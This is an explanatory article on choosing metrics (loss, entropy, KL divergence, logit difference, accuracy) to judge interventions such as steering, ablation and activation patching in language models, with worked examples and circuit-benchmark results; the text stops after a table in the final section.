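# Choosing evaluation metrics for interventions on language models: when loss, entropy and task accuracy disagree

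## Interventions and the numbers used to judge them

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The model writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Other tasks can also be done by predicting tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, do question answering this way by giving the model a question followed by "A:" and looking at which tokens become likely.

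An intervention is a deliberate change to the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to those probabilities) or to its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Some researchers want to know what a part of the network does, so they remove it and see what stops working. Others want to change one behavior, for example to make the model refuse more harmful requests, while leaving everything else the same. Both need a number to measure the effect of the change. Several are in common use, and they often give conflicting results for the same intervention.

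### From text to probabilities

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the text. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still common in this kind of research, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time.

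What makes interventions convenient is that no component overwrites the vector. Each one reads the current state, computes something and adds the result back on. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes it as a plain sum. After the last layer L it is

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{c}\Delta h_c^{(\ell)}$$

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the starting vector and each Δh is what one component c in layer ℓ added.

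Three steps remain. A normalisation puts the vector on a standard scale: it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a scale and a shift learned in training. (Some models, Llama 2 among them, skip the mean subtraction, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).) The model then multiplies the result by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, which produces one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them at every position. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total, so that the whole last stage, in the form that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it, is

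$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h^{(L)})\,W_U\big), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

with LN for the normalisation and W_U for the unembedding matrix.

For example, a model with a three-token vocabulary might be given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" and produce logits of 1.946 for Paris, 0.693 for Rome and 0 for London. The exponentials come to 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

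### Ways to intervene

Steering changes the activations while the model runs, to bring out or suppress a behaviour. The standard recipe adds a vector to the residual stream. For each of 500 concepts, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, generated 72 pairs of responses to the same instruction, one expressing the concept and one not. The simplest method they test subtracts the model's mean activation on the second group from its mean on the first and adds the difference at run time, at a strength that the experimenter sets. Other methods transform the activation, for instance by rotating it towards a target direction without changing its length. A survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, gives the formula for taking a direction v out of an activation R altogether:

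$$R' = R - \frac{R^{\top}v}{|v|^2}\,v$$

The same survey lists a drop in general performance among the risks.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with an uninformative value. This value may be zero (zero ablation), the component's average output (mean ablation) or its output on some unrelated input (resample ablation). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, searched for the constant that does the least damage and compared it with the usual choices. They tested GPT-2 small on prompts that name two people, such as Mary and John, and end just before saying whom Mary is handing something to, so the next word should be "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to "spoofing", in which a badly chosen value deletes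 information and also feeds misleading information to later layers. A large ablation effect may therefore depend as much on the replacement value as on the component.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one recorded on a different prompt. The difference from resample ablation is mostly one of care, since the researcher picks a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with a feed-forward output which, moved from one run into another, flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". The transplant can go either way. An activation from an altered prompt may break the right answer in a clean run, or an activation from the clean run may restore the right answer on the altered prompt. Ferrando and colleagues write the effect of a patch as

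$$\mathrm{diff}\big(f(x),\; f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f^c(x)=\tilde h))\big)$$

which is the difference between the model's normal output on x and its output when component c takes the value h̃. They leave "diff" open. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference are all popular ways to fill it, so the choice of metric is a blank in the very definition of the effect.

Pruning permanently deletes weights, attention heads or whole layers, usually to make a model smaller or faster. Users get the pruned model, whereas an ablation lasts only as long as the experiment. Ferrando and colleagues cite studies from 2019 in which a significant fraction of the heads could be removed without harming performance on downstream tasks.

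Component replacement replaces part of a model with a working substitute, which may be an approximate reconstruction of a layer's output or a layer from another model. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) combines layers from a "student" and a "teacher" model. Although this is called "layer patching", it counts as replacement here because it moves a working layer between models, whereas activation patching inserts an activation recorded on another prompt.

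### The metrics and what they ask

Suppose one of these interventions changes the invented model's output probabilities from Paris 0.7, Rome 0.2, London 0.1 to Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1. The right answer is still Paris.

Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

$$\ell = -\ln p(\text{correct token})$$

Loss measures how little probability the model gave the right token. It is 0 when the model puts all its probability on that token, and it has no upper limit. When the probability of Paris falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the loss rises from −ln 0.7 = 0.357 to −ln 0.5 = 0.693. These values are in nats, the unit for losses computed with the natural logarithm.

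Average loss takes the mean over all N tokens of a text sample and answers how well the model predicts text of that kind:

$$\bar\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The probability a language model assigns to a text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the average loss per token equals the negative log-probability of the whole text divided by the number of tokens.

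Perplexity is the exponential of average loss, exp(ℓ̄), and is easier to read because a model guessing evenly among k tokens would have a perplexity of k. On the single token Paris, the intervention raises perplexity from 1.43 to 2.00, equivalent to an even guess between two tokens. If the sample had a second token, to which the original model gave probability 0.1, the average loss before the intervention would be 1.330 and the perplexity 3.78. Perplexity always ranks two models in the same order as average loss on the same tokens, so reporting both adds no evidence.

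Next-token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, whatever the right answer is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Before the intervention, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.802, and afterwards it is 0.943. The maximum for three tokens is ln 3, about 1.099, when all are equally likely. For GPT-2's full vocabulary, the maximum is about 10.8. The formula resembles the one for loss because entropy is the average loss the model would get if the next token were drawn from the model's own probabilities instead of from real text.

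KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, asks how far the intervention has moved the model's predictions from where they were. With p for the original probabilities and q for the changed ones,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In the example, Paris contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.236, Rome contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.139, and London, whose probability did not change, contributes nothing. The total is 0.097. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match and is never negative, so its value doesn't show whether the intervention improved or damaged the model. It also isn't symmetric. Swapping p and q gives 0.109, so a paper should state which order it used.

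To summarize KL over a set of prompts, *SimMerge* (2026), a paper on model merging, averages it over positions and then over prompts. It also records the median and several quantiles, because the mean alone can obscure a few extreme prompts. In some settings, KL and perplexity nearly coincide. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* tried choosing layers by KL to the teacher, perplexity, and the cosine similarity of last-layer activations. KL and perplexity both did much better than cosine similarity and gave fairly similar results, though KL was more consistent across models. The paper's explanation is that with a strong teacher, closeness to the teacher's predictions and success on the text are very similar signals.

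Logit difference asks how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to one chosen wrong answer:

$$\mathrm{LD} = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The second form holds because both probabilities share the same softmax denominator, which cancels. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the typical case, "Paris" against "Berlin". The choice of wrong answer is part of the metric and can change the result considerably. In the three-city example, Paris minus Rome falls from 1.253 to 0.223, while Paris minus London falls only from 1.946 to 1.609.

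*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options. It uses this comparison because a component can favor the correct option by lowering the logits of the wrong ones, which the correct option's logit alone would not show.

Task accuracy is the share of M test questions that the model answers correctly under a stated scoring rule:

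$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of questions answered correctly}}{M}$$

Task accuracy measures whether the model gets the answer right, with no credit for coming close. The scoring rule needs to be stated because there are several. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has lettered options, and prompts like the one Jurafsky and Martin print end with "Answer:". One natural rule then takes the letter with the highest probability. Another lets the model write freely and looks for a letter in the text. Open-ended instructions may have no single right answer. For these, Yang and colleagues have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, grade how clearly each response expresses the target concept, on a scale of 0, 1 and 2. This is a judge's score, not an accuracy, although the two often appear side by side in results tables. In the example, the rule is to take the most probable token. Paris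 comes first both before and after the intervention, so accuracy on this question stays at 1.

### One change, several verdicts

These are the results for the single invented prompt, with what a researcher must have in hand to compute each.

| Metric | Before | After | Correct answer needed? | Original model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, and average loss over this one token | 0.357 | 0.693 | Yes | No |
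| Perplexity | 1.43 | 2.00 | Yes | No |
| Next-token entropy | 0.802 | 0.943 | No | No |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.097 | No | Yes |
| Logit difference, Paris minus Rome | 1.253 | 0.223 | Yes, and a wrong one | No |
| Task accuracy | 1 | 1 | Yes, and a scoring rule | No |

Any before-and-after comparison requires running the original model at some point, but KL divergence, unlike the other metrics, is undefined for a single model. Loss can be computed on any document because the correct answer is the next token in the text. Logit difference and accuracy require someone to write questions.

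If the prompt had been about the Colosseum and the probabilities had been the same, Rome would be the correct answer. The loss would fall from 1.609 to 0.916, and Rome minus Paris would rise from −1.253 to −0.223, so by both measures the intervention would have helped. Accuracy would stay at 0. Entropy and KL divergence would be the same as in the table, because they don't depend on which answer is correct.

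In an ablation study, "loss" can mean two different things. Li and Janson score an ablated model by its loss against the full model's predictions, which measures how closely it still matches the full model's behavior. They mention that a common alternative is loss against the correct labels, which measures how well the ablated model predicts the right answers. Readers need to check which loss a study uses.

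When Paris is the correct answer, the same intervention nearly doubles the loss, reduces the logit difference by 82%, raises entropy by about 18% and leaves accuracy unchanged. Two researchers could therefore do their arithmetic correctly and still reach different conclusions. One who looked only at accuracy would report that the intervention did nothing, while one who looked at the logit difference would report that it removed most of the model's preference for Paris over Rome.

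These metrics also disagree in real models. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) mean-ablated individual neurons in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B over 4,000 tokens and measured the change in entropy and how often the top token changed. For one group of neurons, ablation changed the entropy but rarely changed the top token, so a test that scores only the top token would have shown almost no effect.

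## Choosing a metric from the question the experiment asks

Most experiments on the inside of a language model ask one of four questions:

- Which component matters for a given behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris"?
- Is a proposed circuit, meaning a small set of components, enough to produce the behaviour with everything else ablated?
- Does a substitute for part of the model leave its predictions as they were?
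- Did the intervention change a behaviour without harming anything else?

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give practical advice on finding components and testing circuits. While exploring, they patch one component at a time across the whole model, and a badly chosen metric can lead them to the wrong one. To confirm a circuit, they patch many components at once and expect a nearly yes-or-no result, on which all the metrics should agree.

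The direction of the patch should be chosen before the metric, because it can determine whether there is any effect to measure. Suppose a later component needs the output of both A and B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong, so A scores zero on every metric. Breaking A in a clean run destroys the behaviour. If either A or B is enough by itself, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, and breaking A does nothing because B still works. Real models contain a milder version of this redundancy, in which backup attention heads partly compensate when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up about 70% of the missing contribution, leaving only about 30% of the original head's effect for any metric to detect.

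### The true next token or the original model's output

A researcher can compare the changed model with the text or with the original model. Let r be the true probabilities of the next token, p the original model's and q the changed model's. The expected change in loss and the KL divergence are then

$$\Delta\ell = \sum_i r_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

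Loss and KL divergence average the same logarithms with different weights. Loss weights each token by how often it actually comes next, while KL divergence weights it by the probability the original model gave it. The two agree when the original model's probabilities are exactly right. Where they are wrong, an intervention can lower the loss by correcting them, but KL divergence still measures the correction as a departure from the original model.

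For a researcher who wants to know what a component does, the original output is the better reference. Imagine a head that makes the model repeat a common misconception. Removing it would lower the loss on accurate text, so a score against the true tokens would suggest that the head contributes nothing useful. It may still be the main reason the model says what it says. The loss against the full model's predictions, which Li and Janson use, splits into two parts:

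$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The ablation does not change the original model's entropy H(p), so the increase in this loss is exactly the KL divergence. The true tokens are the right reference for testing whether the model has become worse at predicting text.

KL divergence is also less noisy than the change in loss, because it uses the original model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, while loss uses only the token that happened to come next in the text. Take the invented intervention that moved Paris, Rome and London from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and suppose the original probabilities were exactly right. The expected change in loss then equals the KL divergence, 0.097. But the change measured on a single token is +0.336 if the token is Paris, −0.693 if it is Rome and 0 if it is London. Its standard deviation is 0.407, more than four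 times the effect. A researcher would need about 1,770 such tokens to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the effect, while KL divergence gives 0.097 from one prompt with no label.

KL divergence removes only the noise from sampling the label. The effect of an intervention also varies from prompt to prompt, so the researcher still needs many prompts.

### The whole distribution or one contrast

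KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary and logit difference only two tokens, so the choice depends on whether the researcher cares about the rest.

The standard example is the indirect-object task (the John-and-Mary prompts from the first section). In an invented run, the original model gives John a probability of 0.5, Mary 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.4. Ablating a head that promotes names in general halves the probabilities of John and Mary, to 0.25 and 0.05, and the other tokens rise proportionally, to a total of 0.7. The logit difference between John and Mary stays at ln 5, or 1.609, but the KL divergence is 0.192 and the loss on John rises by 0.693.

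Zero is the correct answer if the experiment asks how the model picks the right person, since this head has no part in that choice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends logit difference largely for this reason. But zero is wrong if the experiment asks whether a substitute reproduces the model, because the model now writes a name much less often.

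The pair of prompts also has to fit the contrast being measured. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so it identifies components that process the landmark, not those that would respond to any English sentence about a place. When several circuits are of interest, *How to think about activation patching* recommends using several kinds of corrupted prompt to isolate them one at a time.

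### Continuous or discrete

Heimersheim and Nanda's main argument for logit difference is that the residual stream is a sum, so each component's vector adds a fixed amount to the difference between two logits, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference does so whatever the other components have added, but its effect on the probability depends heavily on the starting probability.

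Adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds, p/(1 − p), by e², or about 7.39. If the token's probability starts at 0.50, its odds rise from 1 to 7.39 and its probability rises to 0.88. If its probability starts at 0.99, its odds rise from 99 to about 731 and its probability rises to 0.999.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
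|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | +0.006 | +1.99 | +2 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.38 | +0.57 | +2 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | +0.009 | +0.009 | +2 |

Measured in probability, the same component adds 38 percentage points in the middle of the range and less than one at either end. In a sweep over layers, this can make a steady build-up look like a sudden jump in one layer. Log-probability, which is loss with the sign reversed, follows the logit closely while the token is unlikely, but once the right answer is the top guess, a large increase in its logit can leave the score almost unchanged. Log-probability also rises whether a component promotes the right answer or suppresses its rivals, which may be different mechanisms.

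Accuracy can misrepresent a component's contribution because it changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. Suppose three components each add 2 to a logit difference that would otherwise be −3. Together they bring it to +3, and the model answers correctly. Ablating any one of them leaves +1, so the answer is still correct and none of the three appears to matter. If the starting value had been −5, ablating any one would leave −1 and make the answer wrong, so each would look indispensable even though it still adds only 2. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore avoid accuracy for exploration, but they think it can suit a confirmatory test, where getting the question right is in some sense what the researcher cares about.

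Logit difference has a serious fault of its own, which is that a patch can score well by breaking the model. Zhang and Nanda, like many others, normalise the effect so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean one:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose an invented model gives Paris a probability of 0.8 and Rome 0.04 on the clean prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and the reverse on the corrupted prompt about the Colosseum. The logit difference is then +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted one. Now suppose a patch to the corrupted run damages the model so badly that it assigns equal probability to all 50,257 tokens. The logit difference becomes 0, which the formula counts as restoring half of the behaviour, even though the probability of Paris has fallen from 0.04 to 0.00002. Heimersheim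 and Nanda recommend looking at the log-probability of each answer separately, which exposes this mistake.

They also recommend calculating several metrics every time, since running the model takes far more compute than scoring its output. When the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference the most.

### What the metrics find in GPT-2 small

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of metric matters. They ran the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small with 500 prompts, corrupted each prompt, and then restored the clean output of one attention head at a time. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. In one version they replaced the second mention of the giver with the other name, which reverses the right answer, and in the other they added random noise to the vector for that token. Head 10.7 means head 7 in layer 10,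 with both numbers counted from zero.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swapped | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name swapped | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Name swapped | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise added | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
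| Noise added | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise added | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Earlier work on this circuit had found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 push against the right name. With names swapped, the probability metric misses 11.10 because the corrupted model gives the original answer an average probability of only 0.03. A probability can't go below zero, so no head can lower that average by more than 0.03. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts the threshold at −0.027. A harmful head therefore had to push the probability almost to zero to be detected, and the effect of 11.10 was only −0.022. With noise, the starting probability was 0.13, which left more room for it to fall, and the metric detected 11.10.

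To leave the original answer's probability even less room to fall, Zhang and Nanda then replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which put that probability at about 0.0005. Using probability as the metric, they now detected neither harmful head, but they still detected both using logit difference.

The noisy runs contain an error in the other direction. Head 0.10 appears harmful under both probability and KL divergence, although the earlier work shows that it helps by signalling that a name has appeared twice. Logit difference also gives it a negative effect, though a smaller one, so changing the metric would not have fixed the problem. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise pushed the early layers into a state that never occurred in training, and they recommend swapping tokens instead where possible.

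None of the metrics in the table identifies heads 9.6 and 10.0, which copy the right name into the prediction and are central to the circuit. Zhang and Nanda detected them only when they corrupted the first mentions of the two names instead of the second mention of the giver. Using logit difference, they then found all three copying heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. A researcher who compared metrics only on the original prompts would have seen them agree on five helpful heads and had good reason to feel reassured, but would have missed two of the most important heads.

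The choice of metric can also change where a behaviour seems to happen. An influential earlier hypothesis held that the last token of the subject matters most when a model recalls a fact. Zhang and Nanda studied fact recall in GPT-2 XL by restoring the feed-forward outputs at different tokens of the subject, using 145 pairs of prompts. With noise as the corruption, the total effect at the last token was 1.74 times the effect at the middle tokens when they measured probability, which supports the hypothesis. The ratio was only 0.77 when they measured logit difference, which casts doubt on it.

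Logit difference is not always the best metric. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year, KL divergence flagged a harmful head that logit difference missed. The largest model in these experiments has six billion parameters, and all the models are now old. Probability cannot fall below zero in any model, but the claim that logit difference gives the most sensible list of heads is based on only a handful of tasks.

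### Components that hurt performance

Harmful heads are a bigger problem when we test whether a circuit is sufficient to reproduce a model's behavior. Suppose a model's helpful components contribute +6 to the logit difference and its harmful ones contribute −3, so the full model scores +3. A circuit that omits half of the helpful contribution and all of the harmful components also scores +3, so by logit difference it reproduces the model perfectly. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

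KL divergence is one proposed answer, since it penalises a departure in either direction. It is never negative on any prompt, so if a circuit is too confident on one prompt and not confident enough on another, the errors can't cancel in the average, whereas they can when logit differences are averaged. But KL divergence also captures much variation unrelated to the task, as with the head that promotes names in general. It doesn't reliably detect harmful heads either. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first mentions of the names, they found all three copying heads using KL divergence but missed the harmful heads 10.7 and 11.10, both of which they found using logit difference.

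The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduces, deals with the problem by splitting the question in two. It starts from faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that a circuit C recovers:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Methods for finding circuits can produce them at any size, so the benchmark measures f over the whole range of sizes k, from nothing to the full model, and computes two areas:

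$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, while CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that prefer the right answer as strongly as the full model does, with 0 as the best score. *MIB* treats both goals as valid. A method whose circuits have f = 1 at every size gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A method that leaves out the harmful heads and reaches f = 1.4 at every size gets a better CPR, 1.4, but a worse CMD, 0.4.

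*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which gives its CMD results only in an appendix, objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying harmful components. A method that ranks components by the size of their effect adds strong harmful heads to the circuit early, so it gets a low f and a high CMD. The objection is fair if the aim is a list of influential components. If the aim is a small circuit that behaves like the model, the high CMD is appropriate, because a circuit that has the harmful heads but lacks the helpful ones they normally offset does not behave like the model.

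The benchmark keeps logit difference as its underlying measure, citing Zhang and Nanda, and later work has followed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on an open comparison of methods, sets out the same two scores, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for Llama 3.1. This confirms that the advice is in use on newer models, but it is weaker evidence that the advice is correct, because adopting a metric does not retest it against the alternatives.

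A faithfulness score of 0.9 means little without the ablation method and an estimate of how much the score changes when the prompts change. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation often gave significantly different scores for the same circuit. A post on the same work, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, reports that the published indirect-object circuit was much less faithful than first reported when measured with a more precise method. The post's explanation is that the type of ablation determines which task the circuit has to perform, so there is no single correct circuit for a set of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) adds that researchers often report circuits without checking whether a slightly different sample of prompts would give the same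 one.

### Matching the metric to the question

When the aim is to change a behaviour, closeness to the original model doesn't measure success, because an intervention that did nothing would have a KL divergence of zero. The researcher needs a score for the behaviour itself and a separate check for side effects. *PatchBench* (2026) shows one way to set up the check. It applies AlphaSteer, AdaSteer and two other methods to four models, using 50 failures that each model had produced, and scores them on generated prompts close to each failure as well as on MMLU, the general multiple-choice test. (The benchmark calls this activation patching, but methods such as AlphaSteer are steering as defined earlier.) The two tests cover different risks, since a model could learn to refuse harmless chemistry questions without losing anything on MMLU, or become worse at arithmetic while still handling the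 nearby prompts perfectly.

In the table below, the companion metric is there to catch the likeliest way for the first metric to mislead.

| Question | First metric | Necessary companion | What the companion catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which component matters for a behaviour? | Logit difference | Log-probability of each of the two answers | A patch that scores well by damaging the model |
| Is a circuit enough to produce the behaviour? | Faithfulness in logit difference over a range of sizes: CMD for matching the model, CPR for doing the task | KL divergence from the full model, prompt by prompt | Errors that cancel in the average, and changes outside the chosen pair of answers |
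| Does a substitute reproduce the model? | KL divergence from the original output | Logit difference or accuracy on tasks that rely on the replaced part | Damage to a few prompts that a small average hides |
| Did a behaviour change without harm? | Accuracy or a judge's score on the target behaviour | Scores on nearby prompts that should not change, and a general test | Side effects, both close to the target and far from it |

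## How loss, entropy and accuracy come to disagree

The simplest change that separates the three metrics is to multiply every logit by the same positive number b. The original model has b = 1. A larger b widens the gaps between logits and makes the model more confident, and a smaller b makes it less confident. The "temperature" setting on many language models divides the logits instead, so a temperature of 2 means b = 0.5.

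Multiplying the logits by b keeps them in the same order, so the most probable token stays the same, and so does accuracy if that token is taken as the answer. Greedy decoding, which adds the most probable token at every step, also produces the same text. Accuracy may change under other scoring rules. A model that samples its answers will make different mistakes at different temperatures. Some multiple-choice rules add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each option, and b can change which option has the highest total because the softmax denominator changes by a different amount at each position.

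### How fast entropy and loss change

Write Z for the softmax denominator, so that

$$p_i = \frac{e^{bz_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{bz_j}, \qquad \ln p_i = bz_i - \ln Z$$

Differentiating ln Z with respect to b gives the model's expected logit, which is the average of the logits weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$\frac{d\ln Z}{db} = \sum_i p_i z_i = \bar z$$

Each probability therefore changes at the rate p_i(z_i − z̄). Tokens with above-average logits gain probability and the others lose it. The expected logit itself changes at the rate

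$$\frac{d\bar z}{db} = \sum_i p_i (z_i - \bar z)\, z_i = \mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

which is the variance of the logits under the model's probabilities.

Entropy is minus the expected value of ln p, which comes to ln Z − bz̄. Its derivative is

$$\frac{dH}{db} = \bar z - \bar z - b\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z) = -b\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

A variance is positive unless all the logits are equal, so entropy always falls as b rises.

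The loss on a token whose correct logit is z_c is ln Z − bz_c, so

$$\frac{d\ell}{db} = \bar z - z_c, \qquad \frac{d^2\ell}{db^2} = \mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

On one token, the loss falls as b increases if the correct token's logit is above the model's expected logit, and rises if it is below. The slope of the average loss is the average of z̄ − z_c over all tokens, so it is zero when z̄ and z_c have the same average. The second derivative is never negative, so this point is a minimum, and b is the best scale for that text. A trained model should be close to this scale on text like its training data, because otherwise training could have lowered the loss just by scaling all the logits up or down.

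Now start from the best scale, b = 1, and change it to 1 + δ. With V for the average variance, the changes are approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -V\delta, \qquad \Delta\bar\ell \approx \tfrac{1}{2}V\delta^2$$

When the scale changes by a small fraction δ, entropy changes at first order in δ and loss only at second order. The entropy change is larger by a factor of 2/δ, which is 20 for a 10% change in scale and 200 for a 1% change.

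To check this with the invented Paris prompt, suppose its probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are exactly right, so that Rome comes next a fifth of the time, and that the intervention raises b by 10%.

| | b = 1 | b = 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | Paris | Paris | None |
| Entropy | 0.802 | 0.752 | −0.05 |
| Loss when Paris comes next | 0.357 | 0.315 | −0.04 |
| Loss when Rome comes next | 1.609 | 1.693 | +0.08 |
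| Loss when London comes next | 2.303 | 2.455 | +0.15 |
| Average loss | 0.802 | 0.804 | +0.002 |

The loss on each possible token changes by about as much as the entropy does, or more, but these changes cancel almost completely in the average. So entropy changes 20 times as much as average loss, as the formula predicts.

KL divergence from the original model has the same problem. Its slope is also zero at b = 1, whether or not the original scale was the best one, and it grows as ½Vδ². A small change in confidence therefore produces only a small KL divergence, even when it clearly changes entropy. Logit difference changes at first order because b multiplies it directly.

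The argument extends beyond scaling. If an intervention changes each logit z_i at some rate u_i, entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\mathrm{Cov}_p(\ln p,\, u)$$

*CE-GPPO* (2025), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, derives this formula step by step, and *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) splits the covariance between groups of tokens. Setting u = z recovers −b Var(z). The loss changes at a rate equal to the model's expected u minus the correct token's u. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, this rate averages to zero for every u, so no small change to the logits has a first-order effect on average loss. Such a change still affects entropy to first order unless u is uncorrelated with ln p.

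### Equal loss and accuracy, different entropy

The approximations fail for larger changes, but loss still falls as b approaches its best value and rises beyond it, so two very different levels of confidence can have the same loss.

Consider an invented model that answers questions with two possible answers, and suppose that the answer it prefers is right 80% of the time. It gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.90 on every question. Its average loss is

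$$-0.8\ln 0.90 - 0.2\ln 0.10 = 0.545$$

An intervention then multiplies the logits by about 0.31, which lowers the confidence to 0.665. The average loss is now

$$-0.8\ln 0.665 - 0.2\ln 0.335 = 0.545$$

| Confidence in the preferred answer | Accuracy | Average loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.545 | 0.325 | +0.220 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.665 | 80% | 0.545 | 0.638 | −0.093 |

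A researcher who measured only loss and accuracy would conclude that the intervention did nothing, even though entropy nearly doubled. The model went from overconfident to underconfident, passing the best value of 0.80 on the way. The KL divergence between the two versions is 0.151, so KL divergence does detect a change this large.

The last column applies to any language model. Subtracting the formula for entropy from the formula for loss leaves b(z̄ − z_c), which is b times the slope of the loss. If the average loss is higher than the average entropy, the model is overconfident on that text and a smaller b would lower its loss. If the average loss is lower than the average entropy, a larger b would lower the loss. Entropy alone can't show which change is needed, because either a rise or a fall in entropy can be an improvement.

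### Lower loss, lower accuracy

An intervention can also improve loss while making accuracy worse. Suppose a model answers ten questions with two possible answers each. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on six questions and 0.01 on the other four. An intervention changes the probability of the right answer to 0.49 on all ten.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
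| Average loss | 2.25 | 0.71 |
| Average entropy | 0.438 | 0.693 |

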